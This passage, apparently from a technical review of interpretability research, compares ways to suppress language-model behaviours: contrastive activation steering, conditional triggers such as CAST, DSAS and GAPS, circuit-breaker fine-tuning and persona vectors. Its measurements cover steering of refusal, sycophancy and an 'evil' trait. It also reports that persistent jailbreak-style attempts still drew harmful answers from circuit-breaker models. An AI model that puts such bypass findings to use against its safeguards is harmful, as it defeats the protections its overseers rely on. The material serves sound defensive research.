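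Some of the competition between memory and the prompt happens before these late heads act. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that when a prompt contradicts a fact about something it names, early attention to the contradicting text stops later MLPs from promoting the remembered fact. Blocking that attention made the remembered answer much more likely, and restoring the MLPs' original outputs removed most of the increase. In models with this upstream inhibition, an intervention on late heads can only affect whatever the MLPs still contribute.

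### Turning down a direction

Steering can also target a behaviour without identifying the heads responsible for it. In contrastive activation addition, researchers collect the model's activity on examples that show a behaviour and on matched examples that show its opposite. The steering vector v is the average difference between them. While the model runs, they change the residual stream x at one layer to

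x + αv

where a positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the side effects of steering in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He steered seven behaviours in both directions, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). For each behaviour, he chose the most effective steering strength that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. He then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

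When the loss was limited to one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, only nine still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings did. Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within the limit, so some settings may have failed the one-point limit because there were too few questions.

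Performance outside the three tests worsened more. At the three-point limit, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The maths figure is rough because it comes from 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear drop.

Raj also had the models write free-form responses, which another language model scored from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

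| Behaviour | Turned down | Unsteered | Turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the strengths used came from multiple-choice questions where steering had generally worked. A vector that changes which of two given answers a model prefers may not control the answers the model writes itself.

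### Side effects on other behaviours

Suppressing one behaviour usually changes several others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and had another model score every response for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

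A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Steering often made responses either longer and more detailed or shorter and blunter, and behaviours such as initiative and depth of explanation rose or fell with that change. A vector meant to suppress one habit may therefore work partly by making the model terse.

Engineers often check for side effects by measuring how similar two steering vectors are. Ong and colleagues found that similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, depend on which of the two vectors is applied. In the smallest Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs with reliable effects both ways. A vector's similarity to the refusal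 direction also did not predict whether the vector would weaken refusal.

A better forecast used a model of how a change at one layer spreads to later layers, fitted to ordinary unsteered text. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall for 68% to 78% of the major side effects, which is accurate enough to decide what to test but not to replace testing.

The vectors' size may be part of the problem. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors for simple word tasks were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the model. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four other vectors of the same length had effects of 0.09 or less. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, and three of the comparison vectors had slightly larger effects. In some models, a large enough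 vector can therefore produce the intended result largely regardless of what it represents.

### Adding a trigger

Ordinary steering acts on every prompt, like a suppressor that is always on. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a trigger. Their method, CAST, uses one vector to detect a type of prompt and another to change the response:

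- If the stream's similarity to the condition vector passes a threshold, add αv.
- Otherwise, add nothing.

In their main experiment, the condition was a harmful request and v was a refusal vector. They searched over layers and thresholds and chose the setting that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. The table shows refusal rates before and after on new prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
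|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the condition, the same refusal vector made the models refuse harmless requests too. The condition worked less well when it had to separate similar subjects. For example, making a model refuse everything except one kind of prompt worked better when that kind was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories.

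CAST's trigger is either on or off. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced it with a graded one, called DSAS. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates from the current token's vector how likely the text is to be undesirable. If the estimate is g, the new vector is

(1 − g) × original vector + g × steered vector

so a token with g near zero stays almost unchanged. The researchers trained the classifiers on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They then compared methods at the setting that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by no more than 3%.

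| Percentage of toxic responses | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Steering always on | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| Steering with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

In Gemma, CAST did much worse than steering with no trigger. It also left perplexity and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that its trigger rarely activated.

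A small demonstration shows how a working trigger can keep steering from disrupting unrelated text. The researchers built vectors that steer away from any mention of bananas, then gave the model the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With the vectors always on, the model broke off the story and wrote about computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story, even though the researchers had doubled the overall steering strength.

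Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, made the intervention more selective still. A steering vector has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, and CAST and DSAS change all of them once they act. GAPS leaves out entries whose values don't reliably distinguish desired from undesired text. For each remaining entry, it compares the current value with the typical values in both kinds of text and adds the vector's entry only if

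P(undesired | current value) > ½

An entry that already has a desirable value gets no further push. In Gemma 3 4B, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced them to 0.48% under the same limit on how much ability the model could lose.

Removing a concept was harder. The researchers steered models away from seven everyday concepts, such as football and churches. In Gemma, with GAPS added to CAST, the concept still appeared 49% as often as it did without steering. In Qwen 3 1.7B, it appeared 61% as often.

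*AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a matrix that turns the model's current activity into a steering vector. It constrains the matrix so that activity from harmless prompts produces a vector close to zero, and trains it so that activity from harmful prompts produces one that points towards refusal. The method needs no separate threshold for deciding when to steer, but it still depends on the harmless examples used to set the constraint.

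### Training a model to interrupt itself

Researchers can also train the suppression into the weights. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models so that their internal activity changes course when they begin to produce harmful text. The training has two parts. If h₀ is the original model's activity at a chosen layer and h is the new model's, the losses are

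harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))

ordinary text: ‖h − h₀‖

The first loss falls to zero once the new activity is at right angles to the old, so the later layers no longer receive what they need to continue the harmful answer. The second loss keeps activity on ordinary text close to the original. The method deliberately uses upstream inhibition, and the model often produces nonsense instead of a polite refusal.

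Circuit breakers made Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B much less likely to comply with harmful requests, including many written to get around the models' training, and hardly changed their scores on general tests. The models refused harmless requests somewhat more often. In later tests, stronger and more persistent attempts still drew harmful answers from models trained this way, so the training had made harmful output harder to reach but had not removed the ability to produce it. Unlike CAST, a circuit breaker has no explicit trigger that an engineer could inspect or adjust, because fine-tuning spreads the change across many weights.

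In *Persona Vectors*, a study published by Anthropic, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used steering to limit what fine-tuning teaches a model. In two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found directions for three traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Fine-tuning on flawed data moved the models along these directions and strengthened the traits. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning weakened it, but strong steering also lowered the models' general ability.

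Steering in the opposite direction during training worked better. It limited the unwanted traits and preserved more of the models' general ability than steering afterwards did. The researchers added the unwanted trait's vector while the model learned from the flawed data, then removed it. To use invented numbers, suppose the data would normally push the model 5 units along the trait's direction. If the added vector supplies 4, training changes the weights by only 1, and only that 1 remains once the vector is removed. The method reduces how much of the trait the model learns rather than suppressing it in the finished model, so it has to be in place before the model trains on the flawed data.

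### The case for inhibition as a template

A suppressor with an explicit trigger is easy to inspect. CAST compares one similarity score with a threshold, so an engineer can log the score and adjust the threshold. DSAS gives a value for every token, and these values showed which words in the banana prompts had triggered it.

Small interventions can also have large effects. The two attention values in GPT-2 are one example. Setting the narrow channel between S-inhibition heads and name movers made GPT-2 small much better at completing lists. Transplanting one fully trained suppressing head reversed an early Pythia model's preference for the wrong name.

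Steering and head scaling leave the weights unchanged, so engineers can undo them immediately. Engineers can also apply a suppressor for only one user or task, whereas unlearning and circuit breakers change the model for everyone.

Suppressing an output also leaves the underlying knowledge intact, and erasing that knowledge could do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia because some of its features represent the danger of mixing them. Erasing that knowledge might also remove the trigger for the refusal. A model that keeps the knowledge can still warn someone who asks whether the two products are safe together.

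### The case against

The parts of a model that researchers would like to turn down often have other uses. GPT-2 medium uses 25 of the same heads for names and for coloured objects, and the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured suggest that directions overlap too. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine. Some targets may therefore be separate enough to control, but engineers would have to measure the overlap for each one.

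Other components can compensate for an intervention. When researchers removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads made up for most of the loss. In Gemma, the ten combined removals partly counteracted each other. Recording outputs from an unmodified run addresses this second problem, but it does not stop backup heads from responding to the change.

The triggers for suppression are usually less precise than the condition that matters. Head 10.7 responds to likely repetition rather than falsehood, and when researchers artificially activated Haiku's "known answer" features, it invented a sport for an unknown person. An engineer can choose a better trigger than the one training produced, but only if the model represents the right condition and the examples distinguish it from similar ones. CAST's poor result in Gemma shows that a trigger that works in some models can fail in another.

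Suppression also usually fails to remove its target completely. When GAPS and CAST steered models away from a concept, at least half of the mentions remained, and circuit breakers left harmful abilities that could still be elicited in later tests. A partial reduction may be enough for a user who only wants fewer toxic replies, but it is a much weaker protection when a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

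Finally, promoting a competing behaviour often has the same effect as suppressing the unwanted one. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), researchers made a model answer from a supplied text instead of from memory by multiplying the highest attention score on the text by ten in three layers, before the softmax. They did not need to suppress the remembered answer directly. CAST similarly prevents harmful answers by promoting refusal.

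Suppression had a much larger effect than strengthening in one comparison. In Pythia-1.4B, reversing the head that favoured remembered capitals raised the share of answers taken from the prompt by 60 percentage points, while strengthening a head that favoured the prompt raised it by 12. But these were different heads, and one may have had more influence than the other.

Promotion also specifies what the model should produce, whereas after suppression the model produces whatever output ranks next. For example, GPT-2 often gave neither the true nor the false answer when its copy-suppressing heads were strengthened.
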